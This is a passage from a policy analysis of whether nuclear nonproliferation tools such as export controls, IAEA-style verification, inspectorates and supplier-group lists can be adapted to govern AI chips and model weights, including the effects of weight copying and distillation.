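Nvidia profits from the policy it recommends, and Huang's credibility has suffered. He gave assurances for years that chips were not reaching China, then spent much of the House interview answering "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). Recent sales also complicate the argument. Washington licensed H200 exports, but Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions kept it from selling all the chips its licenses covered. Betz's *Nvidia halts China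 AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026 and then stopped shipping them. If Beijing is also protecting Huawei's market, American permission to sell will not by itself win that market back for Nvidia.

### Beijing's objection

The Chinese government objects to a small group of countries deciding who may buy, not to nonproliferation itself. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and has its own export control law. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by China's State Council Information Office, accuses "a handful of countries" of cutting supply chains and restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology "in the name of nonproliferation". It blames a "small yard with high fences" mentality, nearly the same image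 that Belfield used to recommend chip restrictions.

China has taken this position to the United Nations. In 2021 it submitted a draft resolution asserting the "inalienable right" of all states to the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes, and the General Assembly has since adopted further versions by large majorities. The wording closely follows Article IV of the NPT, which protects civilian nuclear energy. China is in effect claiming the same right to chips and other technology that the treaty gives its members to reactors.

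In 2025 China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, opened an anti-discrimination investigation into US chip measures, including export controls, which it described as an attempt to contain China's advanced computing and AI industries. In a separate statement, MOFCOM said that US actions against Chinese chips and AI seriously violate World Trade Organization rules. Those rules contain a national security exception, which Washington invokes. When the United States warned other countries against using Huawei's Ascend chips in May 2025, a spokesperson quoted by China Daily (2025) said the move deprived those countries of their right to develop advanced chips and AI.

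The charge of discrimination is accurate, because the American chip rules treat buyers differently by country. But the NPT discriminates too, between five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. Its advantage is that the non-nuclear states signed it and got something in return, whereas China never agreed to the chip controls. Beijing's preferred alternative, a universal agreement negotiated through the UN, would be slow. McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that the NPT entered into force about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons.

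### What the critics would build instead

Horowitz and Kahn would start with the institutions that already govern the places where people use AI. Bank regulators would extend their lending rules to AI, product-safety agencies their rules for consumer goods, and armed forces their weapons testing. For international governance, they point to bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel, and the International Telecommunication Union, which does so for communications. They also list the US Food and Drug Administration, a fairly strict model because a company needs its approval before selling a new drug.

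Klyman and Piliero put more weight on promises about conduct. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking, even though neither could stop the other from acquiring the ability to do so. Klyman and Piliero propose a similar US-Chinese pledge to limit the use of AI in influence operations. They would have governments announce AI accidents or the start of large training runs, much as the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement has each navy warn the other of dangerous maneuvers. They also borrow the Outer Space Treaty's rule that a state is responsible for what its companies do. Developers would have to assess the risks of advanced systems in secure facilities before release, as laboratories do with dangerous pathogens.

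Their biological precedent calls for some caution. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection agency, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons program after joining it. Sector rules have a different gap, because an aviation authority can keep an unsafe AI system out of a cockpit but cannot control what a developer trains or stop anyone from stealing it.

McNamara doubts nuclear analogies for similar reasons, since AI is easier to replicate than nuclear weapons and affects far more of society. But McNamara would keep more of the nuclear approach, suggesting that governments could track the chips used to train AI much as they track weapons-grade material, and that a treaty could stigmatize the most dangerous kinds of AI, as the NPT helped stigmatize nuclear weapons.

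### Where the critics could be wrong

The critics' view depends first on how soon substitutes arrive. If Chinese chipmakers stay far behind for another decade or more, the suppliers will have had something to withhold for as long as withholding it may have mattered. Delay was also much of what nuclear controls achieved against states that eventually built a bomb.

The case also requires that models somewhat behind the best can do most of what governments, companies and criminals want, so that holding back the newest chips achieves little. AI's strategic value must keep growing gradually, because a sudden jump to superintelligence would create the kind of threshold that nonproliferation exists to guard. Sector regulators must be able to catch serious harm at the point of use, which Sastry and colleagues doubt.

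Nvidia's argument holds only if Chinese buyers remain dependent on American chips when Washington lets them buy, and if Beijing allows that dependence. The Chinese government's argument depends on states agreeing on universal rules before the technology advances beyond what the negotiations cover.

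## The case for keeping the functions and rebuilding the tools

Some researchers think governments can learn from the nuclear system without settling how closely AI resembles nuclear technology, which is what supporters and critics of the comparison mostly argue about. These researchers ask what job each nuclear tool does, then look for something that could do the same job for AI. For example, a tamper-proof log inside a chip could do for a data center what a seal does for a drum of uranium, though the two devices have little else in common.

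The IAEA's idea of verification suits this approach because it doesn't depend on uranium. Inspectors check that a state's declaration is correct and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and several co-authors, starts from this distinction. For a limit on training, a correct declaration would truthfully describe what the listed chips did, and a complete one would list every large cluster. The paper then assesses possible methods by criteria including the chance of quickly catching a major government determined to cheat, the number of false alarms, and the cost.

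### Krawec's 24 tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, applied this thinking to the IAEA's toolkit. The agency reviews each state's nuclear program about once a year, using what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other information such as news stories or tips from foreign governments. Analysts compare all three, so a false declaration has to match the other two sources to escape notice. Krawec thinks the system works because of this overlap, but takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

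Krawec listed 24 tools from these sources and looked for an equivalent of each for model development and for compute. Four criteria determined how feasible each equivalent was:

- Technical feasibility is how complex the tool would be to build.
- Institutional feasibility depends on whether one party could act alone or several governments would have to cooperate.
- Political feasibility depends on who would be willing and able to use it.
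- Temporal feasibility is whether it could start within about a year or would take many years, even decades.

Of Krawec's three cases, the highest-rated tool is the Open Source Information System, a database of public material. Twice a day, software searches the web for keywords connected with nuclear fuel and collects news, company announcements, scientific articles, photos and social media posts. It tags each item by country, facility and stage of fuel production, and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then confirm or discard the items, which takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day. An AI version would collect model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipping records. Krawec rates its feasibility high because a funded research group could build it without anyone's permission. Epoch AI already does part of this job by publishing estimates of who makes, owns and uses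 AI chips.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as details of uranium ore concentrate exports, shipping routes and transactions below the reporting threshold. They can also report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. AI developers do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec wants them to add known cases of misuse, outside audits and detailed results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These disclosures depend on the companies' goodwill, though Krawec thinks the threat of legislation could encourage them.

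Inventory lists get a low rating. IAEA accounting requires a nuclear facility to itemize its material by type, quantity, form and location. Krawec's equivalent for data centers is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" covering chips, memory, servers, networking and cooling equipment. The obstacle is political, because no international body has the power to demand such a report.

These ratings are one author's judgment. Krawec did not build or test the tools and gives no formula for combining the four criteria into one grade. The grades also mostly reflect how much consent a tool needs, which is a poor guide to how much cheating it would catch. At the IAEA, the public database supplements declarations and inspections. Without those declarations and inspections, it would contain only what companies publish, what leaks, and what journalists find.

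The inventory list would be more useful, and it may be easier to introduce than its grade suggests. A national government could require one from companies under its jurisdiction. If five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI estimates, one US law could cover most of it. American officials would then have the figures, but Beijing would probably want an outside body to confirm them.

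### How researchers use the comparison

Hatz sorted the review's 43 works by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, security strategy, international institutions, or domestic safety rules. Hatz's main finding is that researchers use nuclear history in ways that do not require AI to be much like nuclear technology.

Proponents of rebuilding the tools borrow concepts from arms control. In a study of the 1987 treaty that eliminated US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, Hickey discussed "distinguishability", the ease of telling a permitted system from a banned one. If critics are right that AI has no line between civil and military uses, the concept raises the question of whether designers could create one.

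Researchers also look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. The plan also serves as a precedent for Emery-Xu and colleagues, who feel able to propose something similarly ambitious for AI because governments once seriously discussed giving up control of the atom.

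Hatz found that most authors are wary of copying the IAEA and that many think it wrong to copy any single institution. They expect several overlapping bodies instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts the same, drawing on proposals for separate institutions to assess the science, set and monitor standards, share access to the technology, and research safety.

Hatz's review shows what researchers find useful, but not whether it works. It covers only English-language works that make recommendations for AI from a nuclear case, so most of the researchers it covers had already decided that the comparison was worth making.

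Klyman and Piliero's contrast between nuclear technology and AI relies on hard lines between peaceful and military nuclear programs. The historian Röhrlich makes that contrast look less sharp in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, pointing out that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay. Governments drew it through negotiation, and they adopted the tools they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof. A well-designed replacement for a nuclear tool could also fail if the states concerned refused it.

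### An inspectorate with automatic triggers

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari proposed a new organization to enforce a future AI treaty, leaving aside whether such a treaty is achievable. Their evidence comes from an Uppsala University database of 99 verification arrangements in arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, which they studied at a two-day research event in April 2026.

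States in two-party treaties nearly always inspect each other, but in treaties with many members, about 47 percent of the arrangements use inspectors from an institution, roughly ten times the two-party share. One reason is that 50 states inspecting one another would need 2,450 separate inspection relationships. Another is that states find it harder to dismiss an institution's findings as political. Institutions also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

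The proposed organization would resemble the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, especially in how it involves private industry. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. The new organization's monitoring would be modeled on that of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, whose network of 337 facilities operates continuously. A similar network for AI would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and readings that companies choose to share. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and other sites when the data looked unusual or a member state asked.

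Unusual computing activity would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically. Under existing treaties, one state normally has to accuse another before such an inspection can happen, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that no state does so when a great power backs the suspect.

The triggers would remove that obstacle but create others. A cheating state could withhold or falsify some of the data, and members would have to agree in advance on what counts as suspicious. A low alarm level would send inspectors to harmless data centers, while a high one could let cheating go undetected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet worked out how to set the level.

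They also see three weaknesses in their comparison. Chemical inspectors can look for sarin, which has no civilian use, but AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so the organization would have to revise its inspection procedures constantly. And senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for an IAEA or OPCW inspector. Even at those salaries, 100 inspectors would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, which governments could easily afford. It would be harder to persuade an international organization to pay them so much more than its other staff.

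The treaty data do not show when to build such a body, because they record what governments chose, not how well it worked. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the same database and recommended starting with bilateral government oversight of AI laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate for later. They do agree that institutions matter when relations are hostile, since institutions run 9 of the 13 challenge arrangements in the data.

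The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* considers who would be credible as an inspector. It recommends that countries without leading AI companies, such as Australia, help develop inspection methods, because they have no laboratories of their own to protect and less to gain from spying. Australia hosts 21 of the test-ban network's facilities.

### What an "IAEA for AI" could and could not do

Interest in an international body is growing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, is skeptical. In RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he asked how anyone could lump together developments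 in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to govern them. He prefers some common criteria and minimum guarantees worked out with the leading companies.

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) argues that an AI agency modeled on the IAEA could set standards, inspect, share information and coordinate the response to an emergency. It could also give governments a trusted account of the facts during a dispute. But it could not punish anyone. After inspectors found Iran in violation of the NPT, enforcement depended on the UN Security Council, whose sanctions led to a deal with extensive inspections. The United States withdrew from that deal in 2018, two years after it took effect.

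Chemical weapons inspectors have run into the same limit. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia supported Syria and the Security Council blocked stricter measures. Automatic triggers would have made no difference, because the inspectors had already established the violation.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the case studies behind Wasil's article, raises the possibility of giving the leading AI nations permanent seats or extra votes. That might persuade the United States and China to join, but it could also give them the kind of power Russia used to protect Syria.

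Wasil still thinks an agreement is worthwhile because it need not last forever. It would only have to hold while researchers, perhaps in one joint international laboratory, learned to build advanced AI safely. Wasil suggests they might have 10, 30 or 50 years to do this.

Some of the IAEA's functions may be impossible to rebuild, however. An inspector can count centrifuges without being able to design one. But according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an inspector checking what an AI model can do must be about as capable as the model. If so, an agency could count chips reliably long before it could judge the models trained on them.

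Verification also has to satisfy governments, and engineers cannot decide for them how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. That year's treaty did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. Citing this history in *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that better monitoring of AI can make agreement harder, because a state that fears spying will restrict access, and the resulting doubt will lead its rival to demand more access. Daley recommends joint technical trials before negotiators settle their positions.

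### Where the three views part

Those who would treat chips like fissile material, those who reject the nuclear model and those who would rebuild its tools disagree on eight questions:

1. How much can hardware controls achieve when anyone can copy a trained model? Sastry and colleagues rely on the high cost of training, while Klyman and Piliero think nobody can contain a model after its release.
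2. Can a few supplier states restrict the goods together? Belfield's agreement depends on it, but Chatham House sees allies struggling to plan around Washington's changes of policy.
3. Can end-use checks stop smuggling networks? Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want officials to track every high-end chip. Horowitz and Kahn see the smuggling so far as evidence that tight controls leak.
4. Can officials count chips as the IAEA counts uranium? Chips are easy to measure, but Krawec rates inventory lists low while no authority can require them.
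5. Could inspectors verify what a data center does without learning its owner's secrets? Baker is cautiously optimistic, whereas Daley regards this as unproven against a hostile state.
6. Can controls built into chips replace seals and cameras? Much of the case for redesign depends on this, and so do Belfield's later stages.
7. Does denying technology delay rivals, or does it create them? Huang warns that American restrictions pay for Huawei's growth. Belfield accepts that risk for the sake of an agreement.
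8. Can governments trade access to compute for restraint? O'Keefe and Belfield would offer excluded states a way in, and Krawec suggests studying the IAEA's technical aid program as a model. China objects to a small group of countries setting the terms.

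## How far hardware controls reach when models can be copied

The critics' best point is that governments cannot control a file. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in AI Frontiers that people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely. People can copy and share a trained model the same way. But a copied model still needs chips to run, so hardware controls may limit what its holder can do with it. How much depends on how many chips the model needs and what the holder wants to use it for.

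### Copying and running a trillion-parameter model

A model with one trillion parameters (also called weights), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit a second, which many homes have, can send it in about 2.2 hours.

To run the model, the chips must hold the whole 1,000-gigabyte file in fast memory. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes, so seven chips fall just short. Eight leave 128 gigabytes for the model's working data on every conversation, and long inputs fill that space quickly. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in 2025, is exactly this size. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide*, part of the manual for a free program that runs models, lists a minimum of 16 H800s, 80-gigabyte chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Compression reduces the number of chips needed. According to Moonshot AI's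 *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*, a later version with each weight compressed to half a byte runs on eight H200s.

This minimum has hardly risen as models have grown. Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its compressed file is only 1.56 terabytes and takes about three and a half hours to transfer over the same connection. The American chip designer AMD (2026) had the model running on eight of its own chips when it came out.

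LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) puts the price of an H200 at $2.30 an hour. At that rate, a server with eight of these chips costs $18.40 an hour, or about $161,000 a year. Chip controls are unlikely to keep such a server from a well-funded criminal group, let alone a government.

Running a model on more chips lets it serve more users. The vLLM guide records a test of Kimi K2 on 16 H200s that handled 16 requests at once and produced 339 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 21 for each user. In July 2025, LMSYS used 128 H200s. Thirty-two of them processed incoming text at 224,000 tokens a second, and the other 96 generated answers at 288,000.

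If each question is 2,000 tokens long, as in the LMSYS test, those 32 chips can read about 112 questions a second, or 9.7 million a day, enough for nearly a million people to ask ten questions each. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to limit chatbot use by limiting chips, because 128 chips take up only 16 servers.

Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, need far more computing power because they take in a long record of their previous work at each step. LMSYS mentions typical inputs of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens. At 40,000 tokens, the 32 reading chips can handle only 5.6 requests a second, enough for 56 agents each making one request every ten seconds. A million such agents would need more than half a million chips for reading alone. Software can store and reuse text the model has already processed, but even a tenfold saving would still require some 57,000 chips.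 So a thief with one server can use a very capable model but can't run as many agents as its owner can.

### How nuclear secrets spread

Governments have tried to control dangerous knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of fissile material. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if its inventor has never worked for the government.

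MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the law did not keep the designs secret. The government had already published the Smyth Report, a history of the wartime bomb project, in 1945, and by the next year a high-school physics teacher had reportedly used it to calculate the size of an atomic bomb. In 1979 the Department of Energy sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It failed, and the lawsuit in effect confirmed some of the writer's guesses. A student working on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed 1956 weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

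The Livermore weapons laboratory tested the same question in the 1960s. In its "Nth Country Experiment", which Nautilus describes, three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons produced a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. Espionage spread designs even faster. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and A. Q. Khan later took centrifuge designs from Europe to Pakistan.

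### The skill that nobody wrote down

The usual explanation for why so few states built bombs after the designs leaked is that fissile material is scarce. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb builders also need tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully put into words, like riding a bicycle.

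The wartime project is their first evidence. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had around 3,000 technical staff. Reactor-made plutonium was unsuitable for the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, so the staff had to learn to crush a ball of plutonium with precisely shaped explosives. Casting those explosives without cracks or bubbles was also a serious problem.

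MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. The designers relied on enormous computer simulations but insisted that these did not replace judgment. They considered a prediction pretty good if it was within 25 percent of the explosion's measured force.

The third kind of evidence comes from countries that tried to copy a bomb. Soviet scientists had Fuchs's description and Stalin's full support, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans took to invent the original. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds an American example. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet their first two tests failed, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device.

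These cases are less clear-cut than they look. Much of the Soviet delay came from having to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, so the delay also supports the usual explanation. Livermore's designers were trying out new kinds of bomb instead of copying an old one. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude weapon fairly quickly. Dennis seems about right to conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a bomb program slower, costlier and more prone to failure but does not stop it.

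### Whether AI has an unwritten part

Stolen model weights are more useful than the papers Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. Those papers explained how to build an atomic bomb, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the hardware to run it.

Running it takes some skill, but engineers have written most of that down. LMSYS published its whole 128-chip setup as open source, and the vLLM guide lists the commands. In the guide's test on 16 H200s, one extra setting that anyone can copy raised output from 255 to 339 tokens a second. Dennis describes a similar change in biology. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to make PCR, a method of copying DNA, work at all, but now they buy a machine that does it.

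Training a new model probably involves more unwritten skill. Engineers must choose the data, notice when a run is going wrong, and guess which results from small experiments will still hold at a hundred times the scale. The leading companies publish little about this and pay senior engineers up to several million dollars a year, which suggests that the ability is scarce. But high pay could also reflect the value of secrets that could be written down in a few pages.

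AI has no obvious counterpart to MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews, so the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months. That is far less than the four years the Soviet Union took to build the bomb with a description of it. If tacit skill protects the leading AI companies, it does not protect them for long. The estimate does not show how the followers caught up, though. They may have hired experienced people, read published papers, found the same methods themselves or learned from the leaders' outputs.

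Practice is also much faster in AI than in bomb design. A weapons designer might wait months for a test, while an AI engineer with enough chips can try several ideas in a day. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, which is presumably how much of the skill develops. A company short of chips can read every published paper and still learn more slowly than a rival with plenty. To that extent, controlling hardware also slows the spread of know-how. Secrecy rules for nuclear weapons were meant to do this directly but mostly failed.

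### Export rules for a file

The United States has also tried to control the models themselves. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, added model weights to its list of controlled goods under the code ECCN 4E091. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, this was the first export restriction on model weights. The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would normally refuse a license to send their weights abroad. It also covered some models that foreign companies had trained.

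The category restricted transfers of closed weights only, so a developer could still publish a model for anyone to download. To control weights, the same regulation, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, relied partly on companies that rent out computing and could watch the hardware. It told them to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign customers wanted help training a model that would fall under the category.

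BIS never enforced its control on model weights. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, gives May 15, 2025 as the rule's main compliance date, and that same month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the control, ECCN 4E091, in November 2026. The rule that removed it also tightened controls on renting chips to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

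On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, including Americans. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the order to cybersecurity concerns. The department lifted the order on June 30 after a review, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

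The order worked because Anthropic had never published the weights. Customers sent their requests to computers that the company controlled, so one instruction to one company was enough. If Anthropic had released the models for download, the department could have told it to take them off its website, but thousands of copies would have kept running elsewhere. The order was also blunt, because it cut off domestic users for more than two weeks over a concern about foreign ones. The department could not take back answers that users had already saved.

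### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can train its own model on a strong model's saved answers. In this method, called distillation, the developer sends the strong model a large number of questions and uses the questions and replies as training examples. Replies that lay out the reasoning step by step are especially useful. The developer never sees the strong model's weights. Ten billion tokens of text take up roughly 40 gigabytes, a twenty-fifth the size of the trillion-parameter file.

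In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of large-scale distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly got around regional blocks through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations" and shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

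Chatham House attributed DeepSeek's low-cost model partly to synthetic training data, meaning text that a model produced, and treated this as a reason to doubt that chips are the chokepoint. The agencies claim that much of this data came from American models, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining the data. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek saved its own compute by relying on compute that American companies had used, so its low training cost is weaker evidence that chips are not the chokepoint.

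Parts of the accusation are weak. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. Both were released after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and R1 first appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated V3 and R1, which may account for some of the mismatch, but the dates as printed cannot all be right. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly.

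Reuters reported in November 2026 that, in July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. The American agencies also describe the method as "legitimate and useful", but they object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the companies' terms of use. US developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

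The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could hurt honest customers whom a company wrongly suspects. None of these measures involves chips, and chip rules would do little to stop the copying itself, because the answers come from the American companies' own data centers.

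Moonshot's case should worry advocates of export rules most. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order, to train Kimi K3. Moonshot then published K3's weights. If the allegation is true, by the end of July anyone with eight suitable chips could use some of the capabilities that the Commerce Department had tried to keep from foreigners in June.

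### Which aims survive copying

No government can recall a published model. Even if the US and Chinese governments and Moonshot all wanted to withdraw K3, copies would remain on private disks around the world, and eight chips would be enough to run one. Chip controls therefore cannot keep such a model from a small group, and protection against that danger depends almost entirely on what the developer does before the weights get out.

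Governments could still make a published model harder to use widely. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a government with power over them could forbid them to host a particular model. People with their own servers could still run it, but they would struggle to serve millions of users or run a large number of AI agents without anyone noticing.

Limits on scale still work fairly well when models can be copied, at least for the most demanding uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and running models. That is equivalent to 2 to 3 million H100s, out of a world total of about 20 million, and a thief who copied the weights would not get those chips. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla write in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than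 supply, which puts even the owners of large fleets under pressure. A rival who obtained a model would have to compete for the same chips.

The limit loosens with time, however. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A cap on chips that kept a country to 100,000 agents this year might allow about 180,000 next year. Thresholds based on the number of operations used in training go out of date in the same way.

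Hardware controls can also still slow the development of the next generation of models, although copying weakens this effect. A developer needs large numbers of chips to build a better model, whatever it has copied. But a copy of the leading model can help, because its holder can distill it (train another model on its outputs) privately, without an account that the owner could block. At the speed LMSYS measured, 128 chips generate about 25 billion tokens a day, at least as many as the "billions" that the US agencies accuse Chinese companies of collecting over many months.

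Distillation mostly teaches a model to do what its teacher can already do, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. Copying, like better algorithms, is therefore less of a problem for a government that wants to stay ahead than for one that wants to keep everyone else from gaining a particular ability.

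## Whether a few supplier states can restrict the goods together

Hardware controls can limit the scale at which a rival uses AI only if the countries that sell the hardware refuse the same buyers. One exporter that keeps selling can undo the others' refusals and take their customers. Governments that export nuclear goods have worked on this problem for about fifty years, and they now share two lists of sensitive items and a set of rules for selling them. The countries that make AI hardware have no system as developed, and much of their coordination began with requests from the US government.

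### How the nuclear lists came about

Article III of the NPT, Belfield's model for chips, requires IAEA safeguards when members export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process or produce it, to states without nuclear weapons. The treaty does not list this equipment, so an exporter could win orders by applying the phrase to less equipment than its competitors did. The main suppliers set up the Zangger Committee in 1971 to agree on a common interpretation, and in 1974 they produced a "trigger list". Exporting anything on the list, such as a plant for extracting plutonium, triggers the safeguards requirement.

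Also in 1974, India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany met in London to tighten their export terms. France had refused to sign the NPT, but it could take part because the meetings were about exports, not the treaty. This group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978 and, by its own account, was then inactive until 1991 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

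The Nuclear Suppliers Group became active again because of Iraq, which belonged to the NPT but had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build equipment that was on the group's list. At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the group added a second list for these dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Members also agreed to require, as a condition of nuclear exports, that the buyer's country accept IAEA safeguards on all its present and future nuclear activities. Before that, a state could buy a reactor that was open to inspectors and still run a second program that nobody inspected.

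The group's members also began telling each other about sales they had refused. If Japan refuses to sell a precision machine tool to a company that it suspects of buying for a weapons program, it notifies the other members. If the company then tries a German manufacturer, Germany must consult Japan before approving the sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, calls this the "no undercut" policy. Germany may still approve the sale, but only after learning why Japan refused.

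Two later rules gave governments more discretion. Under a 1994 rule, an exporting government should approve a sale only if it is satisfied that the goods will not help anyone get nuclear weapons, even when the buyer has met every formal condition. A 2004 "catch-all" rule also covers goods on neither list that may be meant for a weapons program.

The group has 48 members, no secretariat and no general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the documents, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the website. The guidelines are not legally binding, and members change them only by consensus. Each government decides on its own export licenses under its own law. In the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Commerce Department handles exports of dual-use goods, the Energy Department handles exports of nuclear technology and assistance,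 and the commission itself handles exports of nuclear material and equipment.

Members have turned down few NPT parties, and almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programs outside safeguards. Most members are also major importers of nuclear goods, and when they buy, they give the same assurances they require of outsiders.

### Why Washington and Moscow cooperated

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on these rules while aiming thousands of warheads at each other. In Asterisk, Robichaud calls their cooperation a "tacit partnership" that began in the 1960s, when both expected a wave of new nuclear states. A secret study that US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave President Kennedy in early 1963 forecast eight more within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

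Several of those countries were American allies or friends, so Washington was trying to restrain its own side as much as its enemies. Moscow worried above all about a West German bomb. Any new nuclear state could also start a crisis that drew in both superpowers.

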